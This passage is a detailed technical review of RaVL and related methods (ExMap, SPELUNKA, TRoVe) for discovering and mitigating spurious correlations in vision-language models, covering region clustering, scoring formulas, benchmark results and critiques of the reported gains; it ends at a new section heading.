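RaVL starts with a model that someone has already fine-tuned, and prepares the class-labelled validation set in five steps:

1. Classify every image zero-shot and store the probability of each class.
2. Divide each image into regions. These can be equal parts, such as quadrants, or boxes from a region proposal network, which suggests where objects might be without naming them.
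3. Compute an embedding for each region with RoIAlign. The image encoder turns a picture into a grid of features, and RoIAlign reads off the features inside a box, interpolating where the box does not line up with the grid.
4. Classify each region zero-shot, as if it were an image of its own.
5. Cluster the embeddings of all the regions with K-Medoids, using cosine distance. This works like k-means, except that the centre of each cluster (the medoid) is one of the actual regions.

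RoIAlign saves time because the encoder processes each image only once, however many boxes it contains. However, each feature in the grid also depends on the surrounding parts of the image, so the embedding of a flower can include information about the butterfly sitting on it.

The Silhouette score determines the number of clusters. For one region, let $a$ be its average distance to the other regions in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the regions in the nearest other cluster. Its score is

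$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which is close to 1 when the region clearly belongs where it is and negative when it would fit better next door. RaVL tries between two and five times as many clusters as there are classes and keeps the number with the highest average score. It needs more clusters than classes because the regions also show grass, furniture, hands and everything else in the pictures.

None of these steps requires a list of names, unlike Yang and colleagues' search with an object detector. A cluster can form around a type of surgical marker that no detector has a label for. The user then looks at the cluster and decides what it shows.

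### Scoring the clusters

Most clusters are harmless, so RaVL computes two scores for each. The cluster influence score tests whether the model's wrong answers come from the regions in the cluster. RaVL considers only classes on which the model is less accurate when the feature is present. For such a class $y$, let $E_c^y$ be the misclassified images of that class with at least one region in cluster $c$. In each of these images $i$, RaVL finds the region $r_i^{\max}$ that gives the highest probability to the class the model wrongly chose. The score is the share of images in which that region belongs to the cluster:

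$$H_c^y=\frac{1}{|E_c^y|}\sum_{i\in E_c^y}\mathbb{1}\big[r_i^{\max}\in c\big]$$

RaVL takes the highest value over all classes as the influence of the cluster, and discards clusters that score below 0.25.

It then ranks the remaining clusters by the cluster performance gap. In class $y$, let $n_{\text{in}}$ be the number of images with the feature and $p_{\text{in}}$ the model's accuracy on them, with $n_{\text{out}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ for the images without it. Then

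$$G_c^y=w_y\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}),\qquad w_y=\frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}},n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}},\qquad G_c=\sum_y|G_c^y|$$

The weight is 1 when half the images of a class have the feature, and it approaches zero when almost all or almost none do. This keeps a few unlucky images from pushing a cluster to the top of the list. (Varma and colleagues state that $G_c^y$ lies between 0 and 1, but by their formula it is negative whenever the feature lowers accuracy.)

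Suppose the validation set contains 100 butterflies and 100 cats, and one cluster consists of flowers:

| Class | Images with flowers | Accuracy | Images without flowers | Accuracy | Weight | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 80 | 90% | 20 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Cat | 30 | 50% | 70 | 85% | 0.6 | −0.21 |

The total gap is 0.20 + 0.21 = 0.41. The influence score uses only the cats, since flowers make the model more accurate on butterflies. The model misclassifies 15 of the 30 cats with flowers. If the flower is the region that looks most like a butterfly in 12 of those 15 images, the influence is 12/15 = 0.8 and the cluster passes easily. To find out which class the model associates with the flower, the user checks which class it classifies less accurately when the flower is absent, which here is the butterfly.

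The influence score helps distinguish spurious features from those that only make an image harder to classify. A cat behind a fence is harder to recognise, so a cluster of fences could have a large performance gap without any spurious correlation. But the region that looks most like the wrong class would usually be some part of the cat, so the fence would have a low influence score. The influence score is less useful when an image contains two of the classes. If an image labelled "butterfly" also shows a cat, and the model answers "cat", the cat region gets a high influence score. With enough such images, RaVL would report cats as a spurious feature, even though the model recognised the cats correctly.

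The weighting also makes RaVL depend on a varied validation set. If that set were a held-out part of the training data, perhaps 98 of the 100 butterflies would have flowers, but only 2 of the 100 cats would. With the same accuracies as before, the flower cluster's total gap would drop from 0.41 to 0.034, and a less important feature could easily outrank it. George had a similar weakness and did much better with a balanced validation set than with a skewed one.

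### A test bed of planted correlations

Such a method is difficult to check on ordinary models because nobody knows what they have learned. Varma and colleagues therefore built 620 fine-tuning datasets, each with a planted correlation, and trained models on them, as in Waterbirds but on a larger scale. One hundred of the datasets use handwritten digits (MNIST) or small pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST), with a red rectangle that mostly appears beside one class, such as the digit nine. The other 520 use photographs from COCO, where people have marked and named the objects. In one of these, pictures of couches tend to contain a person.

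They fine-tuned two CLIP models, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a ResNet-101, on each dataset with three random seeds, keeping the text encoder frozen. They sampled the validation images from the original test sets so that the feature and the class were not correlated.

A planted correlation is only useful for testing if the model learns it. They checked this with two differences in accuracy:

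- on the planted class, accuracy with the feature minus accuracy without it;
- on the other class where the feature does most harm, accuracy without it minus accuracy with it.

Both had to exceed 10 points for all three seeds. This left 654 evaluation settings, which the abstract describes as 654 vision-language models.

The 654 settings almost certainly count each seed separately. Each dataset gives three candidates per model, which are kept or dropped together, so every count should be divisible by three. All four counts are. The smaller model has 129 settings with digits or clothes and 171 with COCO photographs, and the larger model has 162 and 192. The test bed therefore contains 218 combinations of dataset and model. That is still far more than the two or three datasets in most work on spurious correlations, but results from different seeds on the same dataset are not independent evidence.

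Models learned the planted correlation in 97 of 200 combinations with digits or clothes, but in only 121 of 1,040 with COCO photographs. The captions may explain part of the difference. Those for digits and clothes name only the class, just as a caption for a skin photograph would probably not mention a surgeon's pen marks. People wrote the COCO captions to describe the whole picture, and a caption that mentions both the couch and the person can help the model tell them apart.

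### How often RaVL finds the planted feature

RaVL returns its top-ranked cluster, with the regions closest to the medoid first. Precision@10 is the percentage of the first ten regions that show the planted feature. A high value means that someone glancing at those ten regions could identify the feature.

Varma and colleagues compared RaVL with a random ordering, with Yang and colleagues' accuracy-gap ranking, and with three methods that look for groups of images with many errors: George, Domino and Distilling Failures. All of them received the same regions and embeddings. The columns show precision@10 in percent for settings in which both accuracy differences exceeded the given threshold:

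| Method | 10 points (654 settings) | 20 points (369) | 30 points (234) | 40 points (168) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaVL | 61.8 | 76.2 | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 20.0 | 25.3 | 32.1 | 42.0 |
| Domino | 17.1 | 15.0 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| George | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| Distilling Failures | 20.1 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Random ordering | 21.2 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 12.5 |

The 191% improvement over the closest baseline reported in the abstract is a comparison with random ordering (61.8 against 21.2), which scored higher than every competing method. The comparison with Yang and colleagues on strong correlations is more informative, because their ranking clearly works there, and RaVL finds more than twice as many correct regions (91.1% against 42.0%).

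RaVL's precision rises with correlation strength, which suggests that it seldom groups regions showing the spurious feature with regions showing the object itself. Strong correlations could cause such mixing because RaVL clusters regions using the embeddings of the model it is examining, and a model that treats flowers as butterflies might place both in the same cluster.

The other three methods' poor scores are probably weak evidence of how well they do their original task, sorting whole images. *TRoVe* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025) tested them again on models that classify sequences of images. The sequences showed a blue circle moving in one of four directions. A red background, red rectangle or red circle was added mostly to the sequences where the blue circle moved south. Across 101 such models, the precision@10 of Domino, George and Distilling Failures ranged from 45% to 69%,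 depending on the method and the type of feature, compared with 14% to 21% for random ordering. The methods received each sequence as a single unit, which is closer to their intended input than a collection of separate image regions.

RaVL's reported results are a best case for two reasons. First, the tests used true object boxes drawn by people for the COCO photographs, and quadrants for the digits and clothes. Someone with new photographs would have to use proposed boxes, which may cut a flower in half or include the butterfly. Second, Varma and colleagues kept only settings in which the feature raised accuracy on one class and lowered it on another, which is the pattern that produces a large performance gap. The test therefore excluded correlations that did only one of these things.

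Precision also varied widely around the average. In the COCO settings, precision@10 was above 60% in 192 of 363 cases and above 80% in 106. So in almost half of the cases, at least four of the ten regions shown to the user would be something else.

An ablation on the 171 COCO settings with the ResNet-50 separates the effects of the weight and the influence score:

| Ranking | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points | 40 points |
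|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap without the weight | 21.2 | 30.0 | 36.2 | 55.0 |
| Performance gap with the weight | 40.9 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| Weighted gap and influence score (RaVL) | 46.0 | 54.8 | 72.4 | 83.3 |

At the lowest threshold, the weight adds almost 20 points and the influence score only 5. For the strongest correlations, the influence score adds 17 points and the weight 12. Much of RaVL's advantage on these photographs therefore comes from a simple correction for uneven group sizes, which one could also add to Yang and colleagues' ranking.

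The search itself takes little compute. In ten settings that Varma and colleagues timed, computing the region embeddings took about 25 seconds on one GPU, and clustering and scoring took another 3.4 seconds on a CPU.

### Shop signs and metal clips

Varma and colleagues also ran the search on 12 publicly available models without any planted correlation. Ten were versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), which had to sort photographs into the 397 types of scene in the SUN397 dataset. A region proposal network supplied the boxes. For each of four models, the paper describes one cluster and the class it affected most clearly:

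| Model | Feature in the cluster | Scene | Gain in accuracy when the feature is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | shop signs with text | fast food restaurant | 48.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | people | indoor pub | 24.3 points |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-101 | chairs | restaurant patio | 23.3 points |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | green plants and fences | outdoor chicken coop | 18.3 points |

Some of these features may not be spurious. A patio without chairs may not be recognisable as part of a restaurant, even to a person, and the sign above a fast food restaurant often gives its name. RaVL can only show that a feature matters to the model's predictions, so, as with yellow taxis, somebody has to decide whether it belongs to the class.

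Because the performance gap of the top cluster was never zero, Varma and colleagues conclude that all the models had learned spurious correlations. A nonzero gap is weak evidence for this, because the gap adds up absolute differences over all the classes, so chance variation can only increase it. SUN397 has 50 test images per class. Suppose a harmless feature appears in 10 of the 50 images in each of 200 classes, and the model gets 70% of the images right with or without it. Chance alone would then produce a total gap of about 10, and the average gap for the ten models was 9.9. A comparison with randomly assembled clusters would show how much of the gap is not due to chance.

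The other two models were versions of PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on medical images and their captions. They had to recognise enlarged hearts in 489 chest X-rays from Chinese township hospitals, all containing a foreign object such as a clip or a button. RaVL found that the ResNet-50 version was 15.3 points more accurate on enlarged hearts when the X-ray showed metal clips in the patient's clothing.

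This kind of shortcut would worry a hospital, but the evidence for it is weak. The X-rays came without diagnoses, so Varma and colleagues took the class labels from another neural network. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that network, which might itself respond to clips. The figure is also based on very few images. The model's accuracy was 74.2% overall, 14.0% on enlarged hearts and 91.9% on the rest, which implies about 110 images with enlarged hearts. No cluster for this model had a total performance gap above 0.041, so the weight on a 15.3-point difference can be at most 0.27. The formula for the weight then implies that either the images with clips or those without number at most about 15, so the difference amounts to roughly two images.

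An independent check makes such findings more convincing. TRoVe, the later method for image sequences, found a cluster of babies that seemed to make a video model misclassify videos of people sticking their tongues out. A separate object detector then marked the babies in all the videos of that class, and the model's accuracy was 15.4 points lower when a baby was present. Its wrong answers included "baby waking up" and "carrying baby". TRoVe also tests reliance on a feature more directly than RaVL, by repeating a single frame to the length of the video and measuring the model's confidence in its earlier wrong answer. The repeated frame contains no movement, so high confidence suggests that the model is relying on what is in the frame.

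### Features that do not fit in a box

RaVL looks for features that occupy part of an image. Varma and colleagues say it is not designed to find features such as brightness and gender, because these are not confined to one region. For example, every region of a photograph taken at dusk is dark, so each would look like an ordinary object in poor light.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) replaces the regions with words. A multimodal language model captions each image, and a second language model extracts the objects, descriptions and settings mentioned, such as "smartphone", "flat-screen" or "brick wall". Each term becomes a yes-or-no pseudo-label for every image, and the method looks for terms that the model being examined associates with a given class. Captions can describe a setting that fills the whole picture, and each candidate comes with a name, so nobody has to guess what the members of a cluster have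 in common. But the method can miss features that the captions omit. A caption for a chest X-ray may not mention a small clip near the collar, whereas RaVL needs only a box around the clip and an embedding that distinguishes it from its surroundings.

### ExMap: clustering the model's explanations

Another way to use information from inside the image is to find which pixels led to each prediction. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) does this for ordinary image classifiers. It computes a heat map of these pixels for every validation image, clusters the heat maps, and uses the clusters in place of the missing group labels.

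The heat maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the score of the predicted class and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron receives a share of the relevance in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_k=\sum_l\frac{z_{kl}}{z_l+\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_l)}\,R_l$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, $R_l$ is that of neuron $l$ in the next layer, $z_{kl}$ is the contribution of $k$ to $l$, and $z_l$ is the sum of all contributions to $l$. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. (The formula in *ExMap* omits the factor $R_l$, without which no relevance would pass back from the later layers.) At the first layer, this gives a relevance score for every pixel.

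ExMap shrinks the heat maps and clusters them with spectral clustering, which links similar items into a network and cuts it where the links are weakest. It clusters the images of all classes together because this worked better than clustering each class separately. Each combination of cluster and class label counts as a group. Chakraborty and colleagues then refit the last layer of the classifier on equal numbers of images from each inferred group, as in Deep Feature Reweighting.

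George was given the same final step so that heat maps could be compared with features. The table shows worst-group accuracy. UrbanCars contains pictures of city and country cars in which the background and a second object both tend to match the type of car. The table treats each in turn as the spurious attribute.

| Dataset | ERM | Clusters of features (George) | Clusters of heat maps (ExMap) | True group labels |
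|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Coloured digits | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, second object | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

The heat maps are ahead on every dataset, but only by one or two points. It is doubtful that the groups matter at all on Waterbirds, because ExMap refits the last layer on the validation set, which already splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds. Drawing equal numbers from the two classes would remove the correlation without using any groups. The smallest groups of coloured digits have fewer than 50 test images each, so a lead of 0.8 points is less than one image. CelebA is a fairer test, since blond men are as rare in its validation set as in its training set.

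The difference is much larger when both correlations in UrbanCars are present at once. Accuracy on cars with an unusual background and an unusual second object was 69.0 points below the average with ERM, 63.4 points below with George, 30.7 points below with ExMap, and 14.2 points below with true labels for both attributes. Balancing the last layer for the background alone increased the deficit for an unusual second object from 14.2 to 29.2 points, because the classifier switched from relying on the background to relying on the second object. A RaVL user who acts only on the first cluster in the list could run into the same problem.

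Users still cannot tell from ExMap's groups what the misleading feature is. Its heat maps also depend on where the relevant pixels are, so a flower in the top left corner and one in the bottom right would produce different maps. This may matter little in Waterbirds or in CelebA, where the face is always in the same place. RaVL compares the content of regions, so it would put both flowers in one cluster. Chakraborty and colleagues report that ExMap struggles with pictures in which the bird appears with people or other birds. In those pictures, a user would also most need to know which object the model was responding to.

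## 2024: Pseudo-labels for regions and classes, and a loss that uses them

Once RaVL has found a misleading feature, it fine-tunes the model again with a loss that acts on image regions. This loss requires labels for which regions show the feature and which class each image belongs to. The training set has only images and captions, so RaVL has to assign both kinds of label itself.

### Labels from clusters and captions

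RaVL labels the training set in four steps:

1. A region proposal network divides every training image into boxes.
2. The fine-tuned model that RaVL has just examined computes an embedding for each box.
3. Each box joins the nearest of the clusters found on the validation set. Boxes that join the top-ranked cluster count as spurious, and all other boxes count as non-spurious.
4. RaVL searches each caption for the names of the classes. An image whose caption mentions a butterfly gets the pseudo-label "butterfly".

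Varma and colleagues tested this stage with proposed boxes, which are more realistic than the hand-drawn boxes they supplied for the search. But the clusters came from the hand-drawn boxes, so a proposed box that cuts a flower in half is assigned to the right cluster only if it looks enough like a whole flower.

Captions can give the wrong class in several ways. A caption may say "sofa" where the class name is "couch", or not mention the couch at all. It may name two classes, as in "a cat watching a butterfly", although the loss allows only one label per image. A medical report may name a condition to rule it out. Varma and colleagues say that RaVL looks for captions that refer to the class names, but not how it handles these cases, which are probably common in real clinical text. Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues noted in *ViLLA* (2023) that an X-ray often comes with a physician's report that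 describes many distinct attributes, each in its own part of the image.

The RaVL paper does not report how often either kind of pseudo-label was right, although COCO's annotations would have allowed a check.

### Two losses and a penalty

Let $s(r,y)$ be the similarity between the embedding of region $r$ and the text embedding of class name $y$. For image $i$, let $y_i$ be its class pseudo-label and $R_i$ its non-spurious regions. The best match between these regions and a class name is

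$$m_i(y)=\max_{r\in R_i}s(r,y)$$

Let $S$ contain the spurious regions of all the images in the batch, and $Y$ the class names that occur in the batch. The first loss compares class names for a single image:

$$L_R^i=-\log\frac{e^{m_i(y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{y\in Y}e^{m_i(y)/\tau}+P},\qquad P=\sum_{r\in S}\max_{y\in Y}e^{s(r,y)/\tau}$$

The penalty $P$ grows when any spurious region in the batch resembles any of the class names. The second loss compares regions for a single class name:

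$$L_A^i=-\log\frac{e^{m_i(y_i)/\tau}}{e^{m_i(y_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j:\,y_j\neq y_i}e^{m_j(y_i)/\tau}+\sum_{r\in S}e^{s(r,y_i)/\tau}}$$

where $j$ runs over the images in the batch with other class labels. The two losses correspond to the two halves of the CLIP loss, which ask for the right text given an image and the right image given a text. RaVL puts regions in place of whole images and adds the spurious regions as extra wrong answers.

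The total loss also includes the ordinary CLIP loss on images and captions:

$$L=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\lambda)\sum_{i}\big(L_R^i+L_A^i\big)$$

Varma and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.8 and $\tau$ to 0.07. They freeze the text encoder and train only the image encoder, so the embeddings of the class names stay fixed. Training can only lower the region losses by changing the embeddings of the butterfly and flower regions.

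The formula sums the region losses over the batch, while the CLIP loss is normally an average. With a $\lambda$ of 0.8 and the batch size of 128 that Varma and colleagues used, each image's region losses would therefore carry 32 times the weight of its CLIP loss, even though that $\lambda$ appears to favor the CLIP loss. Their code may scale the terms differently, so anyone reimplementing the method from the formula should check the scaling first.

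### A worked example

Suppose the batch contains the classes "butterfly" and "cat" and a single spurious region, a flower. For an image of a butterfly, the terms in $L_R$ might be:

| Region and class name | Similarity | $e^{s/0.07}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Butterfly region and "butterfly" | 0.30 | 72.7 |
| Butterfly region and "cat" | 0.20 | 17.4 |
| Flower region and its closest class name, "butterfly" | 0.32 | 96.7 |

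The loss is

$$-\log\frac{72.7}{72.7+17.4+96.7}\approx 0.94$$

If training lowers the flower's highest similarity to 0.20, its term shrinks from 96.7 to 17.4 and the loss falls to about 0.39, even though the butterfly's embedding has not changed. Without a flower in the batch, the loss would be 0.21.

A real batch of 128 images can contain many flowers, and the penalty adds up all of them. With 60 flowers at 0.32, the loss starts at 4.40, and the flowers account for 98% of the denominator. The similarity between the butterfly and "cat" accounts for only 0.3%, compared with 19% when there are no flowers. As long as the flowers still resemble a class name, this loss does little to teach the model the difference between butterflies and cats.

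$P$ uses each flower region's highest similarity to any class name, so nobody has to specify which class the flower goes with. The penalty moves flower regions away from class names only. If "flower" is not a class name, these regions can stay close to the word "flower", and the model might still be able to find pictures of flowers. Varma and colleagues measured only classification, so they did not test this.

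RaVL keeps the ordinary CLIP loss, which still rewards the model for using flowers as a shortcut, and adds a second loss that discourages this.

### Why the loss uses the best region

Most non-spurious regions do not show the class either. A picture of a butterfly may also contain leaves and grass, and neither should resemble the word "butterfly". If the loss used the average similarity over all regions, the model could lower it by making leaves more similar to "butterfly", which would create a new spurious correlation. Varma and colleagues explain that with the maximum, only one region has to match the class name.

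The disadvantage is that the loss strengthens whichever region already matches best. This makes errors in the region labels costly in two ways:

- **A missed flower.** If RaVL fails to mark the flower in the example, the flower remains among the non-spurious regions. Its similarity of 0.32 to "butterfly" beats the butterfly's 0.30, so the loss rewards the model for making flowers look even more like butterflies. Pictures of cats with unmarked flowers pull the other way, but the training data contain few of these.
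- **A marked butterfly.** A box around the flower may also include the butterfly and still join the flower cluster. The penalty then pushes the butterfly away from its own name. If no other box shows the butterfly, the loss has to raise the similarity of a leaf or a patch of sky instead.

A missing class label can cause a similar problem. If a picture shows a cat and a butterfly but its caption is "a cat on the lawn", the image gets only the label "cat". Both losses then push its most butterfly-like region, which is the actual butterfly, away from "butterfly".

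Taking the maximum also makes it risky to act only on the top-ranked cluster. Suppose butterflies tend to appear with both flowers and a garden net, and flowers are the top-ranked cluster. The net would still be treated as a non-spurious region. Once the flowers no longer help, the net may become the best match for "butterfly" in some pictures, and the loss would strengthen that association.

### When the spurious object is also a class

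Suppose the model has to recognise flowers as well as butterflies and cats. Every flower region is still in the spurious cluster, and its closest class name is now likely to be "flower". The penalty uses only the highest similarity, so it pushes flower regions away from "flower". It doesn't reduce their similarity to "butterfly" until that exceeds their similarity to "flower".

The loss works worse on images labelled "flower". RaVL has removed the flowers from their non-spurious regions, so the loss has to match the word "flower" to something else in the picture, such as a stem or the butterfly on top. $L_A$ also pushes all the flowers in the batch away from the word "flower". The retrained model could learn to recognise flowers by the butterflies on them, which is the reverse of the original mistake.

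This could easily happen in medicine. Varma and colleagues cite models that identified collapsed lungs by relying on chest tubes, which are used to treat them. A hospital might want the same model to detect the tubes as well. The method is much safer when the feature is never a correct answer, as with a surgeon's pen marks on a photograph of skin.

Letting a spurious region match its true class without penalty would presumably avoid the conflict. RaVL has no such rule, and someone would have to name the cluster first. The paper does not discuss this case or report whether any of the planted objects in the COCO tests were also classes.

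### Worst-group accuracy after retraining

Varma and colleagues tested the new loss on their COCO photographs with planted correlations, but report no results for the digits and clothes. They compared it with five alternatives:

- standard fine-tuning with the CLIP loss;
- upsampling, which uses the same loss but draws images from rare groups more often;
- VL-ERM, which adds a classification loss to upsampling;
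- VL-GDRO, which adds a group DRO loss to upsampling;
- the method of Yang and colleagues from 2023, without its language losses because the text encoder was frozen.

The main results cover only settings where the search had largely succeeded. Of the 363 settings with real photographs, they cover the 106 with a precision@10 above 80% and the 192 with a precision@10 above 60%. All figures are mean accuracies in percent.

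| Method | Worst group, 106 settings | Overall, 106 settings | Worst group, 192 settings | Overall, 192 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 31.0 | 64.6 | 31.4 | 64.0 |
| Upsampling | 37.7 | 66.7 | 37.8 | 66.6 |
| VL-ERM | 30.9 | 68.7 | 32.2 | 68.8 |
| VL-GDRO | 31.1 | 68.8 | 33.7 | 69.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 30.7 | 69.2 | 33.6 | 69.8 |
| RaVL | 40.8 | 70.2 | 39.1 | 69.8 |

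The 8.2% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative difference between 40.8 and 37.7, or 3.1 percentage points. It comes from 106 of the 654 settings the abstract mentions. In the larger set of 192, the lead over upsampling is 1.3 points. Even in the best cases, the retrained model misclassifies about six in ten images in its worst group.

All 106 settings are among the 192, so the published averages imply results for the other 86, where precision was above 60% but at most 80%. In those settings, RaVL's worst-group accuracy was about 37.0%, compared with 37.9% for upsampling and 31.9% for standard fine-tuning. A user who saw flowers in seven or eight of the top cluster's ten boxes would probably conclude that RaVL had found the problem. On this evidence, upsampling would have worked at least as well as the region loss in that case, and it is simpler.

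Varma and colleagues report no results for the 171 settings with lower precision. In many of these, RaVL would have marked the wrong objects as spurious, and retraining could have made the model worse.

### Differences between models and correlation strengths

The gain also depends heavily on the model. The table gives worst-group accuracy for each image encoder and for subsets with stronger correlations. In those subsets, the planted object changed the original model's accuracy by more than the stated number of points on both of the test bed's measures.

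| Settings | Standard fine-tuning | Upsampling | RaVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, precision above 60% | 35.8 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
| ResNet-50, precision above 80% | 36.0 | 38.0 | 38.6 |
| and correlation above 20 points | 29.0 | 27.7 | 35.3 |
| and correlation above 30 points | 31.4 | 33.4 | 41.0 |
| and correlation above 40 points | 26.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 |
| ResNet-101, precision above 60% | 28.9 | 38.4 | 40.4 |
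| ResNet-101, precision above 80% | 27.6 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| and correlation above 20 points | 26.4 | 36.0 | 39.7 |
| and correlation above 30 points | 17.3 | 25.6 | 28.8 |

With the ResNet-50, RaVL and upsampling are practically tied on average (36.9% against 36.7%), and most of the headline gain comes from the ResNet-101. But RaVL has a clear lead of 4.6 to 7.6 points on the ResNet-50 when the correlation is strong. This counts in its favour, because that is when a user would most want a remedy. Given an average lead of 0.6 points, RaVL's advantage in the weaker settings must have been very small or negative.

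It is hard to tell how much of this is noise. Varma and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the search but not for the retrained models. The 106 settings include repeated runs with different random seeds, so they could represent as few as 36 combinations of dataset and model. The paper also describes only one evaluation set per setting, which suggests that the final accuracies come from the same images that RaVL searched for the spurious feature. A separate test set would have ruled out any advantage from reusing those images.

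### Accuracy on single regions

Varma and colleagues also classified individual regions instead of whole images, using the true labels of the boxes. This measure would reveal if a model classified a picture of a butterfly correctly but still assigned the flower region to "butterfly".

| Method | Worst group of regions, 106 settings | All regions, 106 settings | Worst group of regions, 192 settings |
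|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 47.4 | 72.9 | 46.9 |
| Upsampling | 52.8 | 74.7 | 52.2 |
| VL-ERM | 50.6 | 75.9 | 50.3 |
| VL-GDRO | 51.0 | 76.0 | 50.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 50.5 | 76.8 | 50.6 |
| RaVL | 58.5 | 79.5 | 57.8 |

RaVL's lead over upsampling is larger on regions, at 5.7 points in the 106 settings, and more stable. In the 86 settings with intermediate precision, where RaVL had no advantage on whole images, the averages still imply a lead of about 5 points on regions.

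Some of this lead follows from the design of the comparison, because RaVL's loss trains the model to match regions with class names and none of the alternatives do. A model will usually score better on a task that resembles its training. The paper also does not explain how the regions were divided into groups for this measure or which names the model could choose from.

Better region embeddings may be useful in themselves, for example for locating a finding on an X-ray, but they do not guarantee better predictions for whole images. With the ResNet-50, in settings with precision above 60%, RaVL's worst-group accuracy was 4.4 points higher than upsampling's on regions but only 0.2 points higher on images.

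### What the shared pseudo-labels isolate

Upsampling, VL-ERM and VL-GDRO received their class and group labels from RaVL. An image labelled "butterfly" with no region in the spurious cluster, for example, belongs to the group of butterflies without flowers. This makes the comparison fairer, because RaVL cannot win simply by knowing about the flowers. The difference between RaVL and these methods reflects how each uses that knowledge. (Varma and colleagues do not state whether the method of Yang and colleagues received the same labels.)

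The results suggest that the labels matter more than the loss. In the 106 settings, upsampling with RaVL's labels improved on standard fine-tuning by 6.7 points, and the region loss added another 3.1. In the 192 settings, the gains were 6.4 and 1.3 points. Someone who wants a simple remedy could therefore run RaVL's search, inspect the top cluster, and sample the rare groups more often during ordinary contrastive fine-tuning. This fits Just Train Twice's finding that rebalancing with rough groups can help a lot.

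VL-ERM and VL-GDRO both include upsampling, yet they score about 7 points below plain upsampling on the worst group. Their overall accuracy is about 2 points higher, so the added classification losses evidently helped the common groups at the expense of the rare ones. Group DRO is supposed to prevent this. It may have failed here for lack of regularisation, which Sagawa and colleagues found to be essential. Varma and colleagues mention early stopping for their own training runs but do not describe tuning the group DRO baseline. The weak results for VL-GDRO are therefore poor evidence that group-based losses cannot work with captions.

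RaVL differs from upsampling both in training on regions and in treating some of them as spurious. Training with the same region losses but without marking any region as spurious would separate the effects of these two differences, but the paper omits this important comparison. *ViLLA*, the same group's earlier method for learning from regions, might also have served as a baseline. The paper also reports no runs without the penalty or without one of the two losses. The steady gain in region accuracy, even where the search was less precise, would be consistent with region training alone producing much of the improvement.

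### Cost and scope

The region losses add an average of 0.15 seconds to each training step on one A100 GPU, or about 20 minutes in total for 10,000 images, a batch size of 128 and the full 100 passes through the data. The second round of fine-tuning adds more time, and it is necessary because RaVL has to examine a fine-tuned model before training the new one.

Like the search, the loss is limited to local features, because RaVL has to divide each image into regions that show the misleading feature and regions that do not. Varma and colleagues designed RaVL for features that occupy a definite place in the image, such as skin markings, medical devices and text on X-rays.

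Even information about a flower is not always confined to the flower's own region, since the embedding of the butterfly region can contain information about its surroundings. Training that embedding to match "butterfly" may therefore also reinforce the flower information in it, even if RaVL marks the flower's region accurately.

This could be a bigger problem for Vision Transformers, where every layer lets each image patch draw on all the others. Varma and colleagues ran the search on several transformer models but retrained only the two ResNets. Many current image-text models use transformers, so whether the region loss works on them is an important open question.

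### Later work

RaVL has influenced later research. Papers that cite it include *Concept Regions Matter*, Zaazou and Thomas's work on background-invariant embeddings, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). However, it is unclear whether anyone outside the original group has rerun its retraining stage, on transformers or otherwise, so the evidence for the region loss still rests on the original experiments.

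The closest successor is TRoVe, the method for image sequences from largely the same group. TRoVe clusters whole video frames instead of regions, so a cluster can also represent a background that fills the picture. In artificial videos of a moving circle, 100% of the ten top-ranked frames showed the planted feature when it was a red background or a red circle, and 97.8% when it was a red rectangle. The strongest competing method, which ranks frames by the model's confidence, reached 61.0% for the background, 58.5% for the circle and 97.8% for the rectangle. These videos are much simpler than photographs, so the figures are not comparable with RaVL's.

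TRoVe does not use the region loss to correct the model. It freezes all the weights and learns a new text prompt for each misleading feature:

1. Take the labelled validation videos that contain at least one frame from the feature's cluster.
2. Learn the prompt vectors that classify these videos most accurately.
3. For each new video, check whether any frame falls in the cluster. If so, classify the video with the learned prompt, and otherwise use the default one.

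Varma and colleagues tested this on videos of human actions that contained one of the 20 highest-ranked features. The table shows how often the correct action was among the model's top five guesses, first for the actions that each feature affected most and then for all of these videos.

| Model | Affected actions, before | Affected actions, after | All selected videos, before | All selected videos, after |
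|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | 51.7% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| ViCLIP-B | 45.3% | 95.8% | 73.4% | 77.7% |
| ViCLIP-L | 71.4% | 96.9% | 77.1% | 80.7% |

The gains on the affected actions are far larger than any RaVL achieved, but they may partly reflect a new shortcut. If a model used to misclassify videos of babies sticking their tongues out, a prompt learned on videos with babies could raise accuracy on them just by favouring "sticking tongue out" whenever a baby appears. Accuracy on all the selected videos also rose, by 3.6 to 4.5 points, so any such bias did not cancel out the benefit. The learned prompts also used labelled examples, while the default prompts did not. Learning prompts on a random selection of labelled videos would show how much of the improvement depends on having found the misleading feature.

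## 2025 and 2026: Separating object from background with segmentation masks

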